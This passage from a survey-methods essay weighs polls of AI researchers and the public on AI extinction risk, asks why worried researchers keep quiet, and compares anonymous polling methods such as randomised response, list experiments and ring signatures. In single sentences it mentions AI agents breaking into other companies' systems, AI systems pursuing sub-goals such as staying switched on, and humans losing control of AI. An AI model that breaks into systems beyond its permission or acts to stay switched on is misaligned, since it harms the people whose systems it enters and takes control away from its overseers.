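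Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the most recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure combines people who want somewhat slower progress with people who want development to stop. How well it describes views across the field depends on who received the questionnaire, how many replied and what other answers they could choose, none of which can be judged from the figure alone.

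Two smaller projects used different questions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with training or publications in machine learning and got 111 replies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the LEAP expert panel's answers from May and June 2026 about a disaster much smaller than extinction.

| Survey | Question | Answer |
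| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | How likely is AI to cause extinction or something similar? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | What one thing most worries you? | 3% named existential risk |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Do the risks outweigh the benefits? | 9% said yes |
| Field, 2025 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
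| Field, 2025 | Do people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI? | 43% agreed |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | How likely is AI to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050? | Median 62% |
| Sandle, 2026 | What should happen to frontier development? | More than half would slow or stop it |

### Greatest worry, probability and preferred policy

One person could give the typical answer to every question in the table. For example, a computer scientist might think AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity and a 95% chance of flooding elections with fake videos. She would name misinformation as her greatest worry because she expects it to happen soon. She might also think AI will probably do more good than harm, largely through medicine, and still want companies to slow down because a 5% chance of extinction is far worse than a few years' delay.

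The UCL survey shows this pattern in a single group of people. Tech Brew (2025) reported from the first results that about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29% were in favour. Those opposed outnumbered the researchers who named existential risk as their top worry by more than ten to one, and those who thought the risks outweighed the benefits by more than four to one. Opposing maximum speed is a milder position than wanting to slow down, but many researchers clearly had doubts about the pace in mid-2024 without being preoccupied with extinction.

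The results of the 2023 and 2024 surveys are also closer when their questions are alike. When AI Impacts asked about particular dangers, researchers ranked disinformation and deepfakes among the most threatening, according to The Decoder. Misinformation was also near the top of the UCL list. In the 2023 survey, 70% of researchers thought that work on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority, a view that someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could easily hold.

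In Field's survey, 77% of respondents said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said people overstate those risks. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements. They could have meant that the danger deserves serious work but people on television exaggerate it.

Asking scientists to weigh benefits against risks is a poor way to measure worry for a similar reason. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey in which Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their attitudes. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Many of them would presumably say the benefits at least balance the risks, and so would count towards a figure like UCL's 87%.

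Some of the answers are in tension, though. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, and it is hard to name a benefit that obviously outweighs that. Researchers who gave 5% in one survey and would have called the benefits greater in another may not have thought through what their number implied, or may have used "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The wording of the 2023 question also affected the answers. When AI Impacts asked other participants specifically about extinction caused by losing control of AI, the median was higher, at 10%, even though this is a narrower possibility.

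The UCL researchers interpret their 3% as a sign that most of the field sees AI as a "normal" technology. The figure doesn't quite support this, because naming one worry doesn't show how large a person's other worries are. They also counted "alignment and control" as a separate category, with 4% of answers, although some people who worry that AI will escape human control are thinking of extinction. Even if the two categories don't overlap, they total only 7%. That is decent evidence that most academic AI researchers did not privately fear extinction in 2024. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and begun writing most of the code at the companies that made them.

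### The distortion argument

Some people who worry about AI think the public underestimates how worried the experts are. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many AI researchers are more worried than they say.
2. They hold back because they fear the consequences or misjudge what their peers think.
3. Researchers who are not worried face less pressure.
4. The public infers what experts think from what experts visibly say.

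Therefore the public sees too little worry.

### Whether researchers are more worried than they say

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that many colleagues privately feared superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade", as Common Dreams reported. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, so he had heard more private conversations about risk than most people. But people choose whom to confide in, and a worried researcher will tend to hear from others who are worried, so his impression, though informed, is not a measure of how common the fear is.

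Interviews provide some support. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company staff. If this is true more widely, the most worried researchers are those whose contracts and equity give them the most reason to keep quiet, and a survey of mostly academics will miss their concern. However, the interviewees were a small, hand-picked group, and the interviews don't show that they said anything different in public.

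Surveys suggest that the first premise is true in a weak sense. Half of the researchers who answered the 2023 extinction question put the probability at 5% or more, and presumably few of them have published their estimate. But most people never publish their opinions on most subjects. The premise is interesting only if researchers would give a lower figure under their own names than anonymously, and none of these surveys compared the two.

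Some researchers openly express alarming views. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". Nanda and Christiano could hardly say much more than this in private. Both are well known and have good prospects elsewhere, so their candour is weak evidence of how openly junior engineers speak, but it shows that observers can't assume every public statement understates the speaker's worry.

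### Why worried researchers stay quiet

Some company staff may plausibly keep quiet out of fear, given what they can lose. There is less support for the idea that researchers keep quiet because they misjudge their peers' views, since the language researchers surveyed in 2022 guessed fairly accurately, on average, how many colleagues thought a catastrophe plausible.

Nobody has established how much of the silence either explanation accounts for. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a survey to find out. It notes that existing surveys measure what researchers believe, and suggests asking when they would act on their concerns and what stops them. It also proposes a conditional pledge, under which researchers would promise to make a sacrifice only if enough others did. Even before the pledge took effect, the number of signers would be stronger evidence of concern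 than an ordinary open letter, because they would be risking more than their reputations.

Many researchers may be silent because they have no settled view on extinction risk, not because they are concealing one. In Field's survey, a third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name, and 63% said the same of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The people who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. Field suggests that explaining the ideas would change minds, but the lack of concern could also come first, since people seldom read about a danger they consider far-fetched.

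The argument that the public gets a distorted picture of researchers' views doesn't depend on why worried researchers keep quiet. If they kept quiet only because they were busy, the public would still hear less from them. The reason does matter for deciding what to do. Legal protection would help people who are afraid, and publishing a poll would help people who think they are alone, but neither would do much for people who are busy.

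### Pressure on researchers who are not worried

An engineer who says her company's product is safe is unlikely to annoy her manager. The third premise is therefore often right at companies that sell AI, but it is less convincing elsewhere.

Field observes that the online argument about existential risk has become tribal, with worried people called "doomers" and enthusiasts called "accelerationists". A researcher who wants to avoid these insults has a reason to stay out of the argument, whatever she thinks about the risk.

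People who work on AI safety have more to lose by doubting the danger. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57, but safety researchers averaged 1.57. A safety researcher who came to share the academics' view would disagree with almost all her colleagues. Her employer and funders may exist to prevent a catastrophe she no longer expects. Only about ten people in the sample were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

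AE Studio's 2024 survey suggests that alignment researchers who doubt that AGI is near may also underestimate how many of their peers agree with them, although AE Studio didn't ask whether anyone had kept quiet. There is good reason to think that doubters in these circles face pressure, but there is no measure of how strong it is.

Outside them, unworried researchers may be quiet without any pressure. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology has nothing urgent to tell a journalist, and journalists have little reason to report that a researcher expects nothing terrible. Some of these researchers do speak out of irritation. In the UCL survey, 5% said hype worried them most, and another 5% named the public's misunderstanding of AI. Both answers were more common than existential risk.

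### Money on both sides

Companies have commercial reasons to reassure people, since customers prefer safe products and frightened voters may demand strict rules. But companies can also benefit from alarm. A warning that a system could overpower humanity also signals to investors that the system is very capable. Alarm can also help a company that wants to slow down without losing ground, because such a company needs its rivals to slow down too.

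By September 2026, the industry's leaders were themselves publicly warning about the risks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, expected the companies' competing incentives to hinder an actual slowdown.

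A speaker with a commercial motive may still be sincere. Pachocki could have been frightened and also aware that a general slowdown would suit OpenAI. But the public hears most from people whose statements, in either direction, affect the value of their companies. O'Donovan's team made a similar complaint when it first published its results. Tech Brew quoted the team as saying that the range of views among researchers was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of whom run AI companies.

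### The arithmetic of visible opinion

Even if the first three premises are true, the public may hear too much worry. Suppose 400 of a field's 1,000 researchers are worried and only 10% of them, or 40, speak publicly. The share of public voices that are worried then depends on how many of the other 600 speak.

| Unworried researchers who speak | Worried voices | Unworried voices | Worried share of voices |
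| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| 10% | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 15% | 40 | 90 | 31% |

In every row, 360 worried researchers stay silent, and all of them could be afraid of their employers. Yet in the first row, worried researchers make up 57% of those who speak publicly, though they are only 40% of the field. The public picture is accurate only in the middle row, where worried and unworried researchers speak at the same rate.

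In general,

worried voices ÷ unworried voices = (W ÷ U) × (a ÷ b)

where W and U are the numbers of worried and unworried researchers, and a and b are the shares of each group who speak. The last factor is the distortion. It depends on the ratio of the two rates, so a field in which hardly anyone speaks can still give an accurate impression, and a talkative field can give a misleading one.

The formula also shows why nobody can infer the share of worried researchers in the field only from those who speak publicly. If 57% of those who speak are worried, the share in the whole field is 40% when worried researchers are twice as likely to speak as the others, 57% when they are equally likely, and 73% when they are half as likely.

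Making it safer for worried researchers to speak doesn't always give the public a more accurate picture of what researchers think. In the first row of the table, suppose that new legal protections double the share of worried researchers who speak, from 10% to 20%, and nothing changes for the others. Then 80 worried researchers and 30 unworried ones speak, so 73% of the speakers are worried, and the public's impression is less accurate than before. The protections could still be worth having, because some of the 40 new speakers may know something important. But journalists and regulators would have to remember that the speakers aren't a representative sample.

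Journalists also distort the picture when they choose whom to quote. In the last row, 31% of the researchers who speak are worried. If reporters were three times as likely to quote a worried researcher as an unworried one, 57% of the quotations would come from worried researchers, and readers would get the same impression as in the first row. Media selection can therefore cancel or outweigh the effects of fear.

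SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios all covered one of the September 2026 warnings, an estimate of extinction risk by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team blames media hype for the prominence of existential risk, which was not among the top ten worries in its survey. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the team did not compare how often the media quoted worried and unworried researchers.

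The result also depends on what "worried" means. If it means thinking that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, as 9% of the UCL respondents did, worried researchers would have to speak more than 13 times as often as the rest to make up 57% of the voices. If it means giving extinction at least a 5% chance, as half of the 2023 respondents did, they would need to speak only a third more often.

To estimate the real ratio, researchers could ask a random sample of the field how worried they are and how often they have spoken publicly in the past year. Verheggen and colleagues' survey of climate scientists came close to this. It found that the few who thought human influence on the climate was insignificant were the most visible in the media, which made the field look less worried than it was. AI researchers may instead look more worried than they are, at least since September 2026, but that is a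 guess based on who was in the news.

### What the public concludes

Americans are worried about AI. In October 2025, well before the company researchers' warnings, Yahoo News and YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely. Other polls asked about the pace of AI development or about possible limits on it:

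- In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe.
- Most of the 1,007 likely voters in AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) preferred safety measures to either a ban or no rules.
- In a poll Common Dreams reported in September 2026, 68% of likely voters backed a bill to pause AI development, including 63% of Republicans.
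- The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- In October 2026, 64% told the AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

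The results differ partly because the polls offered different options. People may pick a pause when the only alternative is no pause, but they often prefer "safety measures" when that is also an option. The first two polls also come from organisations with a position on the question.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, interpreted a Politico poll in September as a sign that people believed AI leaders' warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) noted that a poll in which about two-thirds saw such a risk followed warnings from industry figures. A year earlier, a majority had already called the destruction of humanity likely, but the questions were worded differently, so the polls can't show whether the warnings changed anyone's mind.

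People also have reasons to worry about AI that don't depend on what computer scientists tell them. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, was mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

These polls measure what the public thinks about AI, but the fourth premise is about what the public thinks experts think. Someone could be terrified of AI while believing that most researchers are relaxed about it, and might distrust researchers for that reason. In a 2023 survey, 28% of the UK public said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers who answered a UCL survey a year later. If the public was copying what it took to be expert opinion, it must have thought experts were far gloomier than they were, but it is just as likely that people were forming their own views.

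Pollsters could test how accurately the public perceives AI researchers' views by asking a random sample of people what percentage of researchers hold a particular view, then comparing their guesses with a good survey of researchers. To see whether visible statements affect the guesses, the pollsters could first show an open letter to some respondents, chosen at random, and nothing to the others.

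Campaigners expect the public to draw conclusions from visible statements. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) used the words "Experts agree" to introduce a statement against building AI that can improve itself. In 2024 only 3% of researchers named extinction as their greatest worry, but a reader who took "Experts agree" literally might think fear of extinction united the field. A reader who heard that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks might not guess that about four in ten of them opposed developing it as fast as possible. The public could be overestimating researchers' worry about extinction and underestimating their worry about the pace of development.

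## Anonymous elicitation: methods and their accuracy

An AI researcher who won't sign an open letter may still answer a survey honestly if she is sure nobody can trace the answer to her. Survey researchers have spent sixty years looking for ways to give people that assurance. Most of their methods make the results less precise, and at least one has done badly in recent tests.

### Anonymous and confidential surveys

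Anonymous elicitation is any method of collecting opinions that prevents anyone, including the organisers, from knowing who gave which answer. In a confidential survey, the organisers can find out but promise not to reveal it. Many surveys called anonymous are really confidential, because an organiser who emails each participant a personal link can usually see who gave which answer.

A hacker or a court can obtain confidential answers even when the organiser is honest. Researchers working for Boston College promised former Northern Irish paramilitaries that their interviews would stay secret until they died. US courts ordered the college to hand over some of the recordings, and police collected them in 2013. The 2024 expert survey on the origin of COVID-19 avoided this risk because its organisers never held a record of who gave which answers.

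Removing names does not guarantee anonymity in a small field. A questionnaire that asks for a researcher's country (20 options), subfield (10), career stage (4) and gender (2) allows 1,600 combinations. In a field of 1,000 people, many respondents will be the only person who fits their description, and anyone who knows of just one senior woman working on robotics in Norway can look up her answers.

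Totals can also reveal individual answers. If all six employees of a start-up say that management ignores safety, the manager knows what each of them said. If a department publishes a result for its 12 members and another for the 11 with tenure, subtraction reveals the twelfth member's answer. Organisers can reduce these risks by asking for less background information, using broad categories and publishing nothing about groups smaller than, say, ten. They should also be careful with written comments, because colleagues may recognise the writer's style.

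### Randomised response

In *Randomized Response*, Stanley Warner suggested in 1965 that people might answer more honestly if their answers revealed less, even to the interviewer. Each person belongs to group "A" or group "B" and gets a spinner that points to "A" with probability p and to "B" otherwise. They spin it out of the interviewer's sight and say only whether it points to their own group.

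For an open letter, group A would be the scientists who privately agree with it. If p is 0.7, each scientist has a 70% chance of responding to "I agree with the letter" and a 30% chance of responding to "I do not agree with the letter". The interviewer hears a yes or a no without knowing which sentence it refers to.

Write π for the share of scientists who agree and λ for the share who say yes. Those who agree say yes when they get the first sentence, and those who disagree say yes when they get the second, so

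λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p) = π(2p − 1) + 1 − p

Solving for π gives

π = (λ + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

If 1,000 scientists take part and 46% say yes, the estimate is (0.46 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.4, or 40%. Its standard error, which measures the likely size of the error due to chance, is

√(λ(1 − λ) ÷ n) ÷ (2p − 1)

or about 3.9 percentage points. With a direct question it would be 1.5 points. The researchers would need about 6,500 people to match the precision that a direct question gets from 1,000.

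The protection is partial. Someone who overhears a scientist's answer should raise their estimate of the chance that she agrees from 40% to 61% if she says yes, and lower it to 22% if she says no. Moving p closer to 0.5 hides each scientist's view better but makes the survey's estimate noisier, and at exactly 0.5 the answers contain no information about what scientists think.

Whether the extra noise is worth it depends on how many people would lie if asked directly. Warner compared the methods by their mean squared error, which combines chance error with bias. These are his results for 1,000 people, a true share of 60% and p = 0.7. A ratio below 1 means randomised response is more accurate.

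| Share of group A who deny it when asked directly | Bias of the direct question | Error of randomised response ÷ error of direct question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −3 points | 1.36 |
| 10% | −6 points | 0.40 |
| 30% | −18 points | 0.05 |

Warner assumed that everyone follows the spinner, but a scientist who thinks the letter is nonsense may say no even when the spinner calls for a yes. If 5% of the 1,000 scientists ignored the spinner and always said no, 43.7% would say yes instead of 46%. The estimate would then fall from 40% to 34%, because the formula multiplies any error in the share of yes answers by 2.5.

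Some later versions need no spinner. DRZE's *Randomized response*, from a German bioethics centre, describes a survey on doping in sport that used birthdays instead. People whose mothers were born between January and April had to answer yes, whatever the truth was. The researchers didn't know any mother's birthday, but they knew roughly how common such birthdays are, so they could subtract the forced answers. If a third of respondents must say yes and 60% of all respondents do, the true share is (0.60 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67, or about 40%.

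The birthday method protects only people who answer yes, since nobody has to give a false no. That works for doping surveys, because few athletes mind others knowing they are clean. It would work less well for surveys on AI risk, where a safety researcher who doubts the danger may want to hide a no as much as a company engineer wants to hide a yes. Warner's spinner protects both.

### List experiments

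A list experiment hides a sensitive answer in a count. Researchers could show a random half of their respondents four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a paper this month", and ask how many are true of them, but not which. The other half would see the same four statements plus "I agree with the letter". If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.2, about 40% of respondents agree with the letter. A count reveals whether someone in the second group agrees only if all five statements or none of them are true of her.

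Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. From the counts they print, we can estimate that about 20% of people had received money from a party or politician and about 23% had voted for someone because of such money. The true second figure can't be higher than the first, because nobody can be swayed by money they never got, but chance error of several points in each estimate easily explains the discrepancy.

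Blair and colleagues calculate that estimates from list experiments typically have about 14 times the variance of estimates from direct questions. A direct question to 2,000 people has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and a list experiment would need 28,000 people to match it. With 1,000 people, the list experiment gives the better estimate only if the direct question is biased by more than 5.6 points, according to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which slightly corrects the published figure. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement in only one of them, halves the variance.

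To find out how large the bias usually is, Blair and colleagues collected every list experiment they could find up to the end of 2017. They analysed 264 in which the original researchers had expected people to misreport in a particular direction and had also asked the question directly.

| Topic | Expected error | Average error of the direct question | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Too high | 14 points too high | 21 |
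| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | Too low | 8 points too low | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | Too low | 8 points too low | 19 |
| Voting in an election | Too high | 7 points too high, but possibly zero | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too low | 4 points too high, but possibly zero | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too low | 1 point too low, but possibly zero | 12 |

Researchers who compared list experiments with direct questions conclude that the bias in direct answers is typically smaller than 10 percentage points. But they rarely knew the true answer, so they were comparing two imperfect measures, and list experiments are too noisy to detect small biases. People may also count carelessly, or answer differently just because the list is longer. Of the 166 experiments with enough data to check for the effect of a longer list, 160 passed the test.

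Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport only when four conditions hold. They must have somebody in mind, such as a boss or a neighbour, and think that person could learn their answer. They must also believe they know which answer that person wants, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. An AI company employee may well have her manager in mind, but if she trusts that her manager will never see her answer, a direct question should work. Researchers can often get most of the benefit from a plain anonymous form, without making the results less precise.

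A list experiment can also miss biases that cancel out. Suppose company engineers understate their worry about AI by 10 points and an equal number of safety researchers overstate theirs by 10. The direct question would give the right average, so a list experiment would find no bias. Researchers would have to analyse the groups separately, which takes even larger samples. Even University College London's large 2024 survey had only about 1,000 respondents from outside universities and research organisations. In a group that size, a typical list experiment has a standard error of nearly 6 points.

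### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It is a way of rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. Respondents answer a question and also predict what share of the others will choose each answer. They then earn a score, which Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay*, set out in a form equivalent to

score = log(xₖ ÷ gₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ log(qⱼ ÷ xⱼ)

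Here k is the answer the respondent chose, xₖ is the share of people who chose it, and gₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (the nth root of the product of n predictions). qⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for answer j, and α sets how much accurate predictions count.

The first term rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. If 40% of researchers say they agree with a letter and the geometric mean prediction was 25%, everyone who said they agreed earns log(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47 with natural logarithms. The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. With α = 1, someone who predicted 20% agreement and 80% disagreement loses about 0.1.

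The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A worried researcher might guess that 40% of the field is worried, and expect her unworried colleagues to guess only 20%. She should then expect worry to be more common than people predict on average, so she does best by answering honestly, as long as others do too.

This reasoning can fail when respondents know how their field misjudges its own opinions. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem, but respondents had predicted, on average, that 47% would. If the organisers had used this scoring rule, believers in scaling would have lost about 1 point for saying so and gained about 0.45 by denying it (using the ordinary average for simplicity). Anyone who had read the results could have worked out that believers would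 score higher by lying in a repeat survey.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method on scientists in a study published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at American universities and asked whether they had ever used each of ten questionable research practices. 2,155 responded, though a third of them didn't finish. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay people for their scores. Instead they told one group that a donation to charity would be larger the more truthful their answers were, as judged by the scoring rule. They told the control group only that a donation would be made.

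| Practice | Admitted it, control group | Admitted it, truth serum group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left some of a study's measures out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Stopped collecting data early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Reported an unexpected finding as if predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Left some of a study's conditions out of a paper | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Falsified data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

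The incentive made the most difference for practices that respondents considered harder to defend, as one would expect if it made people more honest. But the effect is clear only in the second and third rows. So few people admitted falsifying data that the difference there could be due to chance.

John and her colleagues also estimated how many psychologists had used each practice without admitting it. They asked respondents what share of psychologists had used the practice, and what share of those would admit it. If 2% admit something and their colleagues think only one in ten of those who did it would, the implied true figure is 20%. By averaging the admission rate with two estimates based on these answers, they concluded that about 9% of psychologists had falsified data, over five times the share who said so. Most of that figure comes from respondents' guesses about other people.

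Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, distrust such guesses. They asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands how often scientists used the ten practices across all their hypothesis tests. These estimates should have been much lower than the share of scientists who had ever used the practices, but they nearly matched the admission rates in the American survey. The students seem to have been judging how plausible each practice sounded.

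Fiedler and Schwarz also objected to the questions. A careful psychologist who runs dozens of extra checks has to leave some measures out of her paper, and would truthfully answer yes to the first item. In their own survey of 1,138 German psychologists, they clarified most of the questions and asked how often people did each thing. About 47% admitted having claimed at least once to have predicted an unexpected result, but across the whole sample, respondents had done so in only about 10% of published findings. A question such as "Have you ever hidden your opinion about AI risk?" would have the same problem, because someone who once changed the subject at a dinner would say yes.

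Other tests of the truth serum have given mixed results. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. People who were paid for their scores claimed to recognise fewer of the fakes. This matters for expert surveys because a third of the experts in the COVID-19 survey claimed to know a paper that didn't exist.

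In the most recent test, Neville and Williams had 877 people rate ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups", and predicted that the truth serum would make them more willing to agree. Agreement was lower with the truth serum, averaging about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 25.0 with ordinary payment. Perhaps people who heard that an algorithm was checking their honesty gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Or the serum may have worked, and the researchers had misjudged which answers people found embarrassing. An earlier study also found no benefit. Both studies had their methods and predictions reviewed in advance.

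Lehmann (2024) reviews the Bayesian truth serum and its many successors, and suggests that simple, intuitive methods may be easier to test and apply. Surveys of AI researchers should still ask respondents to predict how others will answer, because these predictions can be compared with the actual answers to reveal pluralistic ignorance. But there is no good reason yet to pay respondents according to the truth serum's scoring rule.

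### Delphi rounds and expert panels

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts exchange arguments without knowing who made them. A coordinator privately asks each expert for an estimate and the reasons for it. The coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the estimates, such as the median and the middle half of the answers, together with the arguments but no names. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing.

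In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cripple American arms production. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 by the fifth questionnaire. This convergence doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate. Anonymity prevents a junior expert from deferring to a famous one, but she can still drift towards the median to avoid being the odd one out. The first-round answers are therefore the best evidence of what the experts thought independently, and organisers should publish them along with the final ones.

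Panels that survey AI experts repeatedly, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, also publish combined results and keep individual answers private. To track how views change, the organisers have to link each person's answers across rounds. Unless they use codes that even they can't trace, the panel is confidential rather than anonymous, which makes it better suited to forecasts about AI progress than to complaints about an employer.

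### Verified anonymous signatures

A verified anonymous signature appears on a public statement without the signer's name, after someone has checked that the signer belongs to the stated group. About half the signers of the staff letter "We Will Not Be Divided" signed this way.

The letter's organisers asked for proof of employment and promised to delete anonymous signers' identities within 24 hours. One false signature still got onto the letter. Once an identity was deleted, the organisers also could not detect a duplicate, so someone who signed again later would be counted twice.

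Keeping the identities would solve that problem but create a list that an employer might obtain. Replacing each work email address with a scrambled code doesn't help much if the scrambling method is public, because the employer can scramble every address in its directory and look for matches. A better system would scramble the addresses with a secret key, use the codes to reject duplicates while the letter was open, and destroy the key when it closed. Signers should also avoid proving their employment through a work email account, since the employer runs the mail server.

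The kind of anonymity a signer needs depends on whom they are hiding from. When staff at one Canadian university wrote to its leaders, several kept their names off the internet but left them on the list sent to the leadership. That protected them from strangers, but an engineer who fears her manager needs her name kept from management.

### Ring signatures

In 2001, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman described ring signatures, a cryptographic method that proves one member of a group signed a text but doesn't reveal which member.

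Each member of the group has a public function that turns one number into another. Anyone can run it forwards, but only its owner has the private key needed to run it backwards. In a simplified version, suppose the group is Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the text of the letter determines that the outputs of their functions must add up to 100. To sign, Ana picks random inputs for Ben's and Chloe's functions, which give 35 and 48. Her own function must produce 17, so she uses her private key to find an input that does. She publishes all three inputs. A journalist runs them through the public functions and gets 17, 35 and 48, which add up to 100. Someone in the group must have run their function backwards, but all three inputs look equally random, so the journalist can't tell who.

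The other people in a ring don't have to take part or even know about it, so a signature from a ring of 500 employees shows only that one of them agrees. To collect many signatures, organisers would need "linkable" ring signatures, which attach a tag that is the same whenever the same key signs the same letter. Two signatures with the same tag must come from one key, so organisers could reject duplicates without keeping a list of names.

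An employer who got hold of Ana's private key could compute her tag and see whether she had signed. Organisers would need a trustworthy list of public keys for everyone in the group, with one key per person. Many programmers already publish keys for their software, but an atmospheric chemist probably doesn't. She may also trust a colleague's promise to delete an email more than mathematics she can't check.

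### Pledges that stay secret until enough people sign

Conditional pledges protect people from being among the first to speak. Each scientist privately tells an organiser how many others would have to sign before she would. The organiser looks for the largest group in which everyone's condition is met, and publishes only those names. If no such group exists, only the organiser knows who was willing. Max Tegmark's offer to company employees in 2025 worked roughly like this.

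In the earlier example of a cascade, 100 scientists agreed with a statement and their thresholds ran from 0 to 99. Suppose the scientist with a threshold of 1 raises it to 2. If people speak one at a time, the first scientist speaks and nobody follows. With conditional pledges, the organiser can see that the first scientist and the two with thresholds of 2 would form a group of three, giving each of them two companions. The scientist with a threshold of 3 can then join, and so on until all 100 have joined.

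Pledges don't work for every group. If the scientist with a threshold of 1 had left the field instead, only one person would have a threshold of 2. She would need two others to sign with her but would have only the first scientist. Everyone after her would also be one person short, so the organiser could publish only one name.

The organiser of a conditional pledge knows everyone's name, so a leak before the threshold is reached would be worse for those who pledged than signing an ordinary statement. People can also pledge insincerely by naming a threshold they expect will never be reached. Organisers might discourage this by setting one threshold for everyone, but they would lose the more cautious signers if they set it too low.

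### What anonymity does not fix

Anonymity does not correct nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Suppose 60% of respondents agree with a statement, but supporters were twice as likely as everyone else to respond. Then only 43% of the field agrees. Inviting ten times as many people would reduce random sampling error but not this bias.

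Anonymity also can't correct for a badly worded question. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a higher median probability for a narrower danger than for the broader one that included it. Anonymous respondents would presumably have been just as sensitive to the wording as named ones.

People who answer anonymously don't have to defend what they say. This lets a junior researcher contradict her supervisor, but it also lets someone exaggerate to influence headlines or click through the questions without reading them. Nobody can ask a respondent about her evidence afterwards or check whether she owns shares in an AI company.

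An anonymous warning is usually less persuasive than a named one. A senator can ask Geoffrey Hinton to testify but can't call an unidentified Google employee. An anonymous signature also shows less commitment, because the signer risks less. Campaigners who want to show both how common a view is and why people hold it could publish a survey alongside a short list of named scientists willing to answer questions.

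### A survey design for AI researchers

To measure how much AI researchers change their answers when their names are attached, a survey could ask direct questions and randomly assign respondents to answer anonymously or by name. It would not need randomized-response spinners or Bayesian truth serum.

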